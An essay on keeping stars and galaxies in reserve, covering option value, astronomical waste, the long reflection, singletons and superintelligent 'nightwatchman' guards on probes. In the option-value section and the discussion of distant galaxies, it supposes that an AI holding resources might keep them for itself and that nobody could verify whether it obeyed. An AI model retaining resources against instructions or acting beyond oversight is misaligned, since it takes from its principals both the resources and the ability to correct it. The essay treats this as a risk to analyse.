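# Securing cosmic resources without using them: reserves, dormancy and minimal claims

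## Why anyone would hold parts of the universe unused

Some writers on the long-term future have proposed that humanity should keep most of the stars in reserve, and stop others from using them, until people have worked out what the resources are for. A reserve here means matter, energy or territory that someone keeps available for a purpose not yet decided. The candidates are other planetary systems and, beyond them, other galaxies. Most uses would permanently consume these resources. If a civilisation burns a star's hydrogen to run its computers or support its people, no successor can restore that hydrogen.

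Advances in AI could make this a practical question fairly soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and they think it more likely than not that such AI would compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. Suppose they are right, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) ends up running much of the solar system's industry. Within decades it could send machines to nearby stars, and each machine could build a factory there and send out more. The people it works for would still disagree about what to do with the stars. Some would want them to support as many happy lives as possible, while others would prefer fewer and better lives, or would leave most of the sky alone. The AI could start building based on somebody's best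 guess, or it could secure the territory, use as few of its resources as possible and wait for instructions.

### What lies within reach

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds on arrival. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) traces the idea to the posthumous writings of the mathematician John von Neumann, published in 1966, and to a line of authors who argued that waves of such probes could fill the Galaxy in far less time than its present age. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) took 500 tons, from a cautious 1980 design, as an upper bound for the part of the probe that does the copying, and used 30 grams in their own model. They argued that such a small mass was plausible because an acorn can weigh one gram and still build an oak, which makes more acorns. On their figures, six hours of the Sun's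 energy output would launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

How soon anyone could build one is much less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that self-replicating machines and AI would become available "over the next few millennia". *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats large probes as feasible within humanity's immediate capacities. MacAskill and Moorhouse's short timetable depends on AI research, and they calculate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. The "decades" mentioned above therefore rests on a forecast about AI, since no one has yet built such a machine.

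The reachable universe is the region that a probe leaving now at close to light speed could ever get to. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, and past a certain distance the gap ahead of the probe grows faster than even light can close it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. That region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which are less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse say 10 billion galaxies, but a factor of two makes no difference to anything below. Speed matters more, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed, so probes limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts,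 though Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

Even at light speed, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. A probe that travels more than half the maximum distance, or roughly 8 billion light years, can still receive messages from Earth if they leave early enough, but its replies will never reach Earth. Since half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, about seven-eighths of the reachable universe lies beyond that point. If an AI holds a galaxy there on humanity's behalf, nobody on Earth will ever find out whether it followed its instructions.

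The number of parties sending probes also matters. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Such a machine might enforce only a few background rules and be almost invisible in daily life. One advantage Bostrom lists is avoiding a race to colonise space that would "burn up our cosmic commons", which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts for a world without a singleton. In such a race, a party that leaves a star unused leaves it for somebody else to take. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If so, the loss could be permanent,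 because the first arrivals could keep what they took indefinitely.

Holding the stars in reserve therefore requires a singleton, or an equally effective agreement, and there may be little time to set one up. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government stops being a singleton once there are independent colonies within reach of Earth. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no neighbour left to intervene or provide an example to copy.

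### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against leaving the stars idle is in Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars shining into empty space deplete the universe's negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its maximum entropy. All irreversible work and computation must use up negentropy. Bostrom estimated that if ten billion people could live around an average star, and the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, each second of delay in settling it forgoes roughly 10¹⁴ human lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10²⁹.

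Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of even many thousands of years removes a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas a catastrophe that ends humanity before it spreads removes all of it. If the resource lasts a billion years or more, one per cent of its value corresponds to at least ten million years of use, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for the same reason, putting the loss from delay at about one part in five billion per year.

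The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that writers now often use the phrase to mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of late expansion. The looser sense matters more for reserves, since a reserve should prevent flawed expansion.

Giving weight only to people who already exist is a reason to build superintelligence sooner, but it has little bearing on distant galaxies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines the question of timing from this point of view, leaving the impersonal perspective aside. It finds that moving fast is often worth a high probability of catastrophe, because people alive today will otherwise die of old age and disease. A superintelligence could surely produce all the medicine and wealth it could offer them from the matter of one solar system. A galaxy a billion light years away can do nothing for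 them for at least a billion years.

So waiting loses little by either way of counting, but that isn't a reason to wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety should come before speed. Once the danger has passed, the same arithmetic favours starting at once, because every further second of delay means fewer lives and no added safety. Justifying holding the stars unused after that point requires a second argument, about what to do with them.

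### Not knowing what the stars are for

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should pause for a "long reflection", in which people would work out their values before taking any irreversible step. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues for this pause from moral uncertainty, partly by using historical examples. If people had settled the Galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. People in the earlier periods thought their own morals were sound, as people do today.

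The rest of the case concerns moral theories that agree fairly well on Earth but disagree when applied to a galaxy. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding, so anyone below the threshold lowers the total. If a billion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, totalism scores the population at plus one billion and the critical-level view scores it at minus one billion. A planner who filled galaxies with such people could not undo a choice that is very good under totalism and very bad under the critical-level view.

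The essay goes further, arguing that following the wrong theory would lose nearly all the achievable value. That claim holds if the best use of a galaxy under one theory is nearly worthless under the others, and is weaker to the extent that a rich and varied civilisation would score fairly well under most of them. The essay also predicts that AI could complete a thousand years' worth of reflection in a few years, which would mean that waiting sacrifices little, but critics doubt that reflection alone would settle such questions.

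Humanity could also launch probes before deciding what they should do, which reduces the conflict with Bostrom's arithmetic. A probe that travels at 99% of light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away arrives about ten million years after a light signal that left on the same day. Humanity could therefore think for a few million years after launch and still send instructions that would overtake the probe. For a star ten light years away, instructions would have to leave within about five weeks of the launch to arrive before the probe. A probe sent to a nearby star may therefore arrive long before anyone knows what to tell it to do, and it will have to hold the resources there unused until instructions come.

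### Option value

Economists worked out the logic of such waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that a planner may develop now or later. Nobody knows yet what the wilderness is worth, and development is permanent. If the planner preserves the land now, she can still decide whether to develop it once she has better information. Preservation therefore has value beyond the expected benefits of the wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result independently, using the example of a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

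This extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on a dislike of risk. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The result is well supported when the choice is all or nothing, but it can fail when choices are a matter of degree and preferences are more complicated. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such case, in which people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

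A galaxy meets the three conditions at least as well as a forest does, but waiting to use it has more drawbacks. A forest renews itself while the planner decides, and the planner can normally rely on the law and the police to keep loggers out. Stars burn down whether or not anyone uses them, no authority protects them, and people who want to wait would have to rely on a distant machine to hand the stars over later.

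A small example brings these differences into the calculation. It is an original illustration and comes from none of the works named so far. Suppose that a reserve has two possible uses, each equally likely to be the right one, and that the right use is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Choosing now yields 50 on average. Holding the reserve until the answer arrives yields

100 × (1 − d) × s × f

where d is the share of the reserve that nature destroys in the meantime, s is the chance that no rival takes it, and f is the chance that the holder, the AI in control of it, releases it as instructed. Holding wins when (1 − d) × s × f is greater than one half. Later sections examine d, s and f in turn; the values below are only for practice.

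| Share lost (d) | No rival takes it (s) | Holder releases it (f) | Expected value of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95% | 89 | Hold |
| 1% | 80% | 80% | 63 | Hold |
| 1% | 70% | 70% | 49 | Choose now |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 49 | Choose now |

Because the factors multiply, a few moderate weaknesses are enough to make the plan fail. If (1 − d), s and f are all equal, each has to exceed about 79%. In the bottom row, the plan fails despite excellent security against rivals, because the holder has an even chance of keeping the reserve for itself.

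Someone who ignored the prospect of learning would expect to choose just as blindly later as today, and would value the held reserve at 50 × (1 − d) × s × f, which can never exceed 50. The prospect of learning doubles that value, and the increase is the option value. In the second row of the table it is about 32, and without it nobody would hold anything.

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the example. If the planner is already 90% sure which use is right, choosing now yields 90, and the three factors together have to exceed 90%. If the wrong use is still worth 60, because a decent civilisation has some value under most theories, choosing now yields 80 and the threshold rises to 80%. If the wrong use is worth minus 60, as it might be where one theory's ideal is terrible under another, the threshold drops to 20%. The example also assigns zero value to a reserve that a rival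 takes, which is harsh because the rival might put it to good use. The more likely that is, the less there is to gain from keeping rivals out.

The case for holding is strongest if waiting is certain to settle the question. If there is only an even chance of an answer, and the planner must otherwise guess after all, the product of d, s and f must exceed two-thirds for holding to be better than choosing now. If reflection never produces an answer, holding cannot be better, whatever the values of d, s and f.

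## Claiming, guarding, conserving and using: what each word means

Holding a star can mean very different things. A government that promises to stay away from a star holds it in some sense, though the promise binds only that government and changes nothing at the star. A machine that takes the star apart to save its hydrogen also holds it in some sense, but rebuilds the whole system to do so.

To claim a thing is to assert to others a right to decide what happens to it. A minimal claim is the least taking or presence that keeps the thing available for the claimant to decide about later. How little is enough depends on who else could reach it. If nobody else can reach a star, the claimant can stay at home. If rivals can reach it but keep their agreements, an entry in a register is enough. If rivals take whatever they can, the claimant needs a machine there.

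### From staying away to stockpiling

The table orders seven ways of holding a star by how much they take. A holder can combine several of them.

| Way of holding | What it changes at the star | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Nothing | Only the party that abstains |
| Declaring a claim | Nothing | Nobody, unless others choose to respect it |
| Registering a claim by agreement | Nothing | The parties to the agreement |
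| Leaving a marker or dormant probe | Adds one small object | Those who notice it and respect its owner |
| Posting a guard | Turns a little rock and starlight into machinery | Everyone the guard can stop, including its owner's own side |
| Conserving | Moves or rearranges part of the reserve | Nobody, since it works against natural loss |
| Stockpiling | Extracts matter or energy and stores it | Nobody by itself, though it can supply a guard |

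Abstaining protects a star only if everyone abstains. In *Space governance*, a careers guide to the subject, 80,000 Hours warns that long delays can require more agreement than is feasible, because companies want to pursue a growing industry and governments fear that an adversary will dominate space. It considers it more promising to decide beforehand how to settle disputes and allocate property.

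A claimant can declare what they want, but the declaration has no force of its own. *On owning galaxies* argues against the expectation that today's property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence and that shares in AI companies will therefore one day buy galaxies. If that argument is right, a declaration made now is worth little, because it depends on later, stronger parties choosing to honour it.

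Registering a claim adds other people's consent to it. *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* (Bruhns and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes that settlers occupy limited plots and hold exclusive economic rights there without claiming sovereignty, while a Mars Secretariat with limited power helps the parties communicate. This scheme gives rights to those who settle, so a register of reserves would have to differ by recording plots that nobody occupies. A register could also leave out most of space. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to a scenario in which people hold property rights in galaxies, suggested allocating the first 1,000 light years now and dealing with everything farther away shell by shell.

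The idea of a machine that waits at a star goes back to Ronald Bracewell, who suggested that alien civilisations might leave such machines near inhabited planets. *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes how they could watch for ages and make contact once the inhabitants had radio or spaceflight. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) reports Bracewell's guess that the computer on board need be no larger than a human head. Ellery et al. (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite a rule of thumb in space engineering that a device undergoes ten times more wear when it is active than when it is dormant.

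A state that placed a marker of this kind would have a stronger legal claim to the marker than to the star. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) explains that states keep ownership of what they launch, and jurisdiction over it, but that the Outer Space Treaty limits their territorial expansion. Mere presence may still keep others out. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concern that the first nation to reach the Moon could prevent others from establishing themselves there, despite the treaty.

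A guard is a machine or institution placed at a reserve to stop others from taking or spending it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, imagine a civilisation that sleeps until the universe is colder and leaves autonomous systems to watch its domain. These systems would stop invaders and young civilisations from reducing the domain's value, and members of the sleeping civilisation from starting early. Sandberg and his colleagues expect that the machinery could have a "minuscule footprint" and still last, because accidents are unlikely to destroy every redundant copy at once.

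Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would let the colonists govern themselves but prevent them from seizing other people's stars, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. These guards would watch over settled systems, so the proposal is similar to the idea of an AI that holds empty territory, but not the same.

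Conservation slows the natural loss of a reserve, for example by preventing gas from escaping a galaxy, but it does not stop theft. Stockpiling weapons or spare parts can help with that, and Sandberg and colleagues think it likely that a spacefaring civilisation could build arbitrarily large stockpiles of equipment to fend off incursions. But a stockpile of fuel may be easier to steal than the star it came from.

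### Three things "using" can mean

To use something is to draw on it for a purpose, which can happen in at least three ways. Using a thing up leaves less of it for anyone later, as when a reactor burns hydrogen. Altering a thing changes its condition or arrangement, even if all its matter remains. Gaining from control means benefiting from deciding what happens to a thing, which can leave the thing itself unchanged. Its owner may use it as a deterrent, pledge it as collateral, or bargain with it.

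Nuclear weapons are a good example of gaining from control. In *The Doomsday Machine*, which Mark Wolverton reviewed for Undark, the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg argues that, contrary to common belief, these weapons have been used since 1945. He lists 25 occasions on which American presidents used them to try to get their way without firing them, as one uses a gun by pointing it at somebody.

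A national park with rangers comes close to being held without being used in any of these ways. Rangers wear down paths and burn fuel, but the fuel comes from outside, so they use up almost nothing of the park and alter it slightly. The state may gain a little from ticket sales or prestige. A reserve in space differs because a guard at a distant star has no outside supplier and would probably have to live off the reserve. The reserve's purpose, unlike the park's, is also still undecided. The park would be a closer comparison if its rangers expected that their successors might be told to build a city there.

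An oil field under embargo is nearly the opposite. Suppose a government stops pumping and refuses to sell until its neighbours sign a treaty. It uses up no oil and alters nothing underground, but it still benefits every day from controlling the field, because its neighbours need the oil. It could also borrow against the field. Anyone who checks a reserve only for missing matter would overlook these benefits.

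A probe that only broadcasts "taken" uses some energy and alters almost nothing, but its message may not reach its audience. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) estimates that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously and $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses, at prices on Earth. Benford (2008), in *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, found that affordable beacons would have narrow beams, which a distant observer would see only briefly. A rival could therefore set out without receiving the message, or receive it and ignore it. Because the probe only declares a claim, its owner gets the benefits of control only to the extent that listeners comply.

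A guard built from one asteroid consumes more, though still very little. An asteroid one kilometre across, at twice the density of water, has a mass of about 10¹² kg. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) reports proposed designs of hundreds to thousands of tons, so the asteroid would supply about a million guards of a thousand tons each. The whole asteroid belt contains 2 × 10²¹ kg, according to Harry's *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026). Building the guard alters the asteroid but uses up only energy, since the atoms are still there and can be melted down. The owner gains far more in control than the guard consumes, because machinery made from one asteroid may decide who gets the star and all its planets.

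The guard also has to stop building, because a machine that can replace its own parts from local rock can also copy itself, and unlimited copying would consume the reserve. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests limiting the number of generations and using error-correcting codes so that copying errors do not remove the limit.

The hardest case is a star that the holder dims to save its fuel. Removing gas from a star lowers the pressure in its core, which slows fusion. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated in *Lazarus Stars* that keeping the sunlight reaching Earth constant would require removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg from the Sun each year, or a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. This would use between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's energy output, depending on the method. Harry simulated a faster rate, which would remove 13% of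 the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years. Estimates of how much longer the hydrogen in the Sun's core would last range from 400 million years in Harry's simulation to 10 billion in Scoggins and Kipping's calculation.

Of these examples, dimming a star alters the reserve most, although the purpose is to avoid using it up. Its success depends partly on where the removed gas goes. In one version that Scoggins and Kipping consider, the gas leaves the system, so the holder prolongs the star's life by throwing away part of the reserve. If the gas stays nearby, the holder has a stockpile, and has already supplied the roughly 2 × 10¹¹ joules per kilogram that a thief would have needed to lift it out of the star. Beneficiaries who turn out to want the star as it was also lose something, because the holder has already decided for them. A holder who wants to keep every option open therefore can't assume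 that conserving a star is safer than leaving it alone.

### Whether securing without using is incoherent

One could object that the whole idea contradicts itself. Put as three premises, in an original formulation, the argument runs:

1. To secure a reserve, a holder needs the power to exclude others from it.
2. That power consists of matter and energy, such as sensors, machines and fuel.
3. Drawing on matter and energy is using them.

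If all three are true, nobody can secure a reserve without using it.

The first premise holds only when somebody would otherwise take the reserve. Even then, the holder may be able to keep others out without being at the reserve. If every possible rival starts from the solar system, an authority that controls launches there can protect all the stars without touching any of them. Forethought's nightwatchmen would apply the same method at each settled star, by stopping probes that don't carry a nightwatchman of their own. Controlling launches cannot stop anyone who has already left, or civilisations that began elsewhere.

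The second premise is hard to deny, since even a treaty depends on officials who eat and computers that use electricity. But the conclusion follows only if the matter and energy come from the reserve, which the premise does not establish. A police station can protect a forest without being built from its wood. It is realistic to assume, though, that a machine that has to last billions of years at a distant star would draw on the reserve, so we can fairly grant the objector this point.

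The word "use" changes meaning between the third premise and the conclusion. In the premise it means using up or altering some matter and energy, but in the conclusion it suggests that the reserve is no longer available for a later decision, which would defeat the purpose of holding it. A watchman who burns one log from a woodpile to stay awake has used up the log but still has the rest of the pile. The argument does establish that a guard living off a reserve cannot preserve all of it. That matters only if the guard needs a substantial share, which has to be calculated.

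Take one star like the Sun, with a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kg, and a guard that draws 10¹⁰ watts for ten billion years. The wattage is an assumption. Sandberg and colleagues compare that amount of power to the output of a large power plant, but nobody has designed such a guard, and whether one so small could defeat a determined rival is a separate question. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the guard spends

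10¹⁰ W × 10¹⁰ years × 3.16 × 10⁷ s per year ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ joules.

Dividing by the square of the speed of light gives the equivalent mass:

m = E / c² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁰ kg.

This is less than two parts in 10²⁰ of the star. The Sun gives off the same amount of energy in about eight seconds. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a star like the Sun radiates away about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. That is nearly 40 million billion times what the guard uses.

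The mass figure understates the fuel a guard would need, because no known engine turns matter entirely into energy. The fusion reactions that Harry proposes for reactors on the giant planets would yield 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, so a guard running on them would need about 2.4 × 10¹³ kg of helium and hydrogen. That is still about one part in 10¹⁷ of the star's mass. A guard with solar panels would need no fuel. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, panels with an efficiency of 20% would have to cover a square about six kilometres on a side. The star would have sent that light into space anyway, so the beneficiaries would lose nothing unless somebody was going to collect the light or stop the star from shining.

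Repairs would use little of the reserve. If a thousand-ton guard replaced its entire body every thousand years and recycled nothing, it would use 10¹³ kg of material in ten billion years, or one part in 200 million of an asteroid belt like ours. Adding this to d, the share of the reserve that nature destroys, would not noticeably change the result of the formula for the value of holding.

The incoherence argument would remain weak against a lone guard even if the assumed wattage were far too low. The guard would need nearly 400 trillion times as much power to draw even 1% of a Sun-like star's output. Some ways of holding resources do need that much, such as removing gas from the Sun, which Harry estimates would take about 1% of its output. A defender who had to match the weapons of a well-supplied attacker might need even more. The argument therefore has some force against large conservation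 projects and arms races, where the holder may use a noticeable part of what it is trying to keep.

### The power that comes with keeping others out

Another objection is that keeping others out already counts as use because it gives the holder power. Reducing what the guard consumes does not answer this objection. Even if the guard consumed nothing, its owner would still decide who could enter, and other parties would have to take that into account.

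Some philosophical accounts of power support this objection. *Is Power Noumenal in Nature* examines Rainer Forst's definition, on which one agent has power over another if the first can motivate the second to think or act in a way the second otherwise would not. Forst calls such power "noumenal" because it works by changing people's reasons. On this definition, a guard at a star has power over a fleet that turns back because of it, even if the guard never fires.

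A party's power also depends on what everyone else has. Peter Morriss argued that it is a fallacy to reduce power to resources. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that there is no fallacy if resources are measured relative to other people's, since the power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. On that view, a party that shuts its rivals out of a galaxy becomes more powerful because they have less, even if it uses none of the galaxy's stars. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* warns that a single state or firm that acquired enough of the solar system's resources could become more powerful than everyone else combined.

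Research on cautious AI systems draws a related distinction between changing the world and gaining the ability to change it. One way to prevent side effects is to penalise an AI for altering its surroundings. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead penalises it for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. The experiments took place in small grid worlds. If the same penalties were applied to an AI guarding a galaxy, the first would be small because the galaxy would look almost untouched, but the second might be very large because the AI could have become far more able to achieve nearly any goal.

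So if gaining from control counts as use, nobody can secure a reserve against unwilling rivals without using it. The best reply is that the holder does have power, but the power to keep others out is separate from the power to set terms for letting them in. The government with the oil field profits from its embargo because it can offer to lift it. A guard that cannot sell, pledge or destroy the reserve, and can release it only on the beneficiaries' instructions, has nothing to offer in a bargain. It is like a bank clerk guarding a vault with a time lock, who keeps everyone else from the money but cannot get at it either.

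Forethought's nightwatchman would have similarly limited powers. It would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" inside the colony, meaning that nobody there could overpower it, but it would enforce only a short list of prohibitions and let legitimate authorities change them. The proposal depends on strong guarantees that it would do nothing else, and Forethought would probably oppose it without them. Power limited like this need not be objectionable. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* points out that power over others is not inherently wrong, and that they may even welcome it. People who want a galaxy left alone until they have made up their minds could reasonably welcome a guard that stops any of them from seizing it.

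That reply works best when the beneficiaries include everyone the guard keeps out. If the guard takes instructions from a single country, the bargaining power only moves from the machine to that country, which can promise or refuse its rivals a share from the first day. Even a reserve for all of humanity would give humanity power over any other civilisation that wanted the resources.

Taking away the guard's bargaining power can also make it less effective. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation might use scorched-earth tactics so that an invader would use up its own resources and gain nothing. This threat can deter invaders only if the guard can destroy what it protects. A guard without that ability is safer for the beneficiaries but deters invaders less, so its owner would have to compensate with more machinery, which would use more of the reserve.

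## Proposals to keep space in reserve

The proposals below raise the same questions as a plan for an AI to hold empty territory until humans decide how to use it: who holds the reserve, how much the holder takes at the start, who decides later, and what event releases it. None is exactly such a plan, because some don't involve AI, some concern territory where people already live, and one would carry the resources away.

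### Delaying departure

Under Ord's long reflection, applied to space, humanity itself would hold the stars in reserve by not going to them. It would take nothing at the start and decide later what to do with them. Ord sets no date for the reflection to end. *The Precipice* says people need not answer every question first, as long as they are confident about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step. Ending the reserve therefore depends on someone judging that people are confident enough, and Ord names no institution to do this.

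Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests rules that could implement a delay. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, require multilateral approval, sign non-binding agreements, or promote a norm. The rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

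The main proposal for distant stars is a clause that negotiators could add to any new space treaty, making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would permit only journeys that inspectors had verified as scientific. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would require a high degree of international consensus, and suggests that such a clause might meet little opposition because space lawyers are paying so little attention to the matter.

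Forethought also wants limits inside the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If one country captured much of the Sun's output first, a treaty about the stars would depend on that country's goodwill.

Requiring broad consent makes both early departure and release harder. Suppose that 190 states must all agree, and that each has an independent 1% chance of refusing for good. The chance that they ever release anything is then 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. This would lower f in the formula for the value of holding, even if every machine obeyed its instructions. Requiring only a two-thirds majority would almost remove the problem, but a third of the world's states might then see the stars used for purposes they reject.

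### The power needed to forbid departure

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model predicts a wasteful race to the stars, nevertheless objects to the long reflection. In a 2021 essay, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson pointed out that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson concluded that this coordination would amount to a world government. Such a government might also be slow to end the reflection.

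The best reply is to forbid much less. A ban on leaving the solar system would let languages, religions, families and economies change freely. It would also be easier to enforce than a ban on new ideas or software. Forethought notes that industrial growth involves visible physical changes and longer delays, which make it easier to regulate.

But the launches themselves could be small. Take Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 30 grams for the part of a probe that does the copying. At 99% of light speed, its kinetic energy would be

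E = (γ − 1)mc² ≈ 6.1 × 0.03 kg × 9 × 10¹⁶ m²/s² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ joules,

where γ, the relativistic factor, is about 7.1. That is roughly what the world now consumes in a quarter of an hour. Fuel for slowing down at the other end would multiply the figure, but an economy that had captured even a billionth of the Sun's output could supply the basic amount in less than a twentieth of a second. Inspectors would have to watch every machine in the solar system that could put so much energy into so small an object, and a single miss could be enough.

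The reply therefore answers only part of Hanson's objection. A launch ban is far less oppressive than a general freeze, but it still needs an authority with access to every large industrial site. People might tolerate its inspections if AI can compress a thousand years of thinking into a few, as *For A Deep Reflection* predicts. But if the reflection takes ten thousand years, they would be living under what is effectively a world government for all that time.

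Expiry dates are one way to keep such an authority from becoming permanent. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, and it says nobody yet has the wisdom to settle how space resources should be used. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent settlement opened after five years, and the settlement took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

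Intelsat's members wanted a working network, so they had a reason to keep cooperating when the interim agreements ran out. A ban on leaving the solar system is different because its expiry could start a race. Parties who expected to win would prepare their probes in advance and vote against renewal. A safer arrangement would let the authority's powers expire but keep all parties' claims frozen, though somebody would still have to enforce the freeze.

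### Leaving a fixed share alone

People can limit how much of space they use without agreeing on when humanity has thought enough. In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed, in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?*, that people should develop at most one-eighth of the solar system and leave the rest alone. They thought it would be a long time before this limit held anyone back. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore.

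They chose one-eighth because of how exponential growth works. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years:

ln 2 / ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years.

Starting from today's small base, the economy would take around 400 years to reach one-eighth of the resources, but only 60 more to reach all of them, because its use would double every 20 years. People who waited until half the resources were gone would have 20 years to convert an economy built on growth into one that could live without it. Elvis and Milligan doubted that societies can change course so fast, and pointed to climate change as an example of how badly they do when they start late.

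The 400-year figure depends on the growth rate. Forethought considers an economy that doubles every six months. At that rate, the same twenty or so doublings would take ten years, and the last three, from one-eighth use to exhaustion, would take 18 months. A one-eighth limit would leave very little time to stop, so a society expecting explosive growth would need to set the limit much lower. To keep a 60-year margin at that rate, it would have to stop 120 doublings before exhaustion, which means using essentially nothing.

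Beyond the solar system, expansion at a constant speed would not be exponential. A sphere with one-eighth the volume of a larger sphere has half its radius. Ignoring the expansion of space, settlers moving outwards at a steady speed would therefore take as long to get from one-eighth of the volume to the whole as they took to reach one-eighth. They would have plenty of warning before reaching the whole, but after millions of years there might be nobody able to recall them.

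The rule is incomplete as a reserve. Elvis and Milligan describe the remaining seven-eighths as wilderness, which already settles its purpose, and they set no date or procedure for releasing it. Whoever adopts the rule holds the remainder, but the rule makes no provision for guarding it. The rule would come closer to a reserve if the parties could amend it later, although each would then have an interest in amending it too soon.

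### A guard on every probe

Both delay and a fixed share assume that somebody can keep probes from leaving. Forethought instead assumes that people leave and settle wherever they like, and its nightwatchman is meant to make that safe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already proposed a similar machine as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

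Forethought puts the guard on the probe so that it can prevent aggression on the spot, because help from elsewhere would come too late. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. The guard would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new AIs so that it could stay stronger than the colony. It would also stop probes that carried no guard and block launches that broke agreed rules against wasteful racing.

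The guard also has to leave no later than the first dangerous probe, since a guard sent later might never catch up or might lose the fight. Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot copy themselves. It accepts that designing the guard and choosing its rules could delay the first departure, so the proposal includes a waiting period much like Ord's.

If everyone later voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, they would all learn what to look for. Forethought acknowledges that settlements far enough away will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre. It expects few scientific updates to be necessary, because physics should be nearly complete before anyone leaves. That is less reassuring about morality, because if people came to see a common practice as cruel only after contact had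 ended, the nightwatchmen beyond reach would go on permitting it.

Forethought concedes several drawbacks. Choosing the rules is a form of lock-in. Rules that are too broad or too rigid could stop moral progress, and dangerous people could get around rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. The guards might have to monitor every large industrial plant, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. A fault shared by all the guards would put every colony at risk, because each guard is stronger than the colony it watches.

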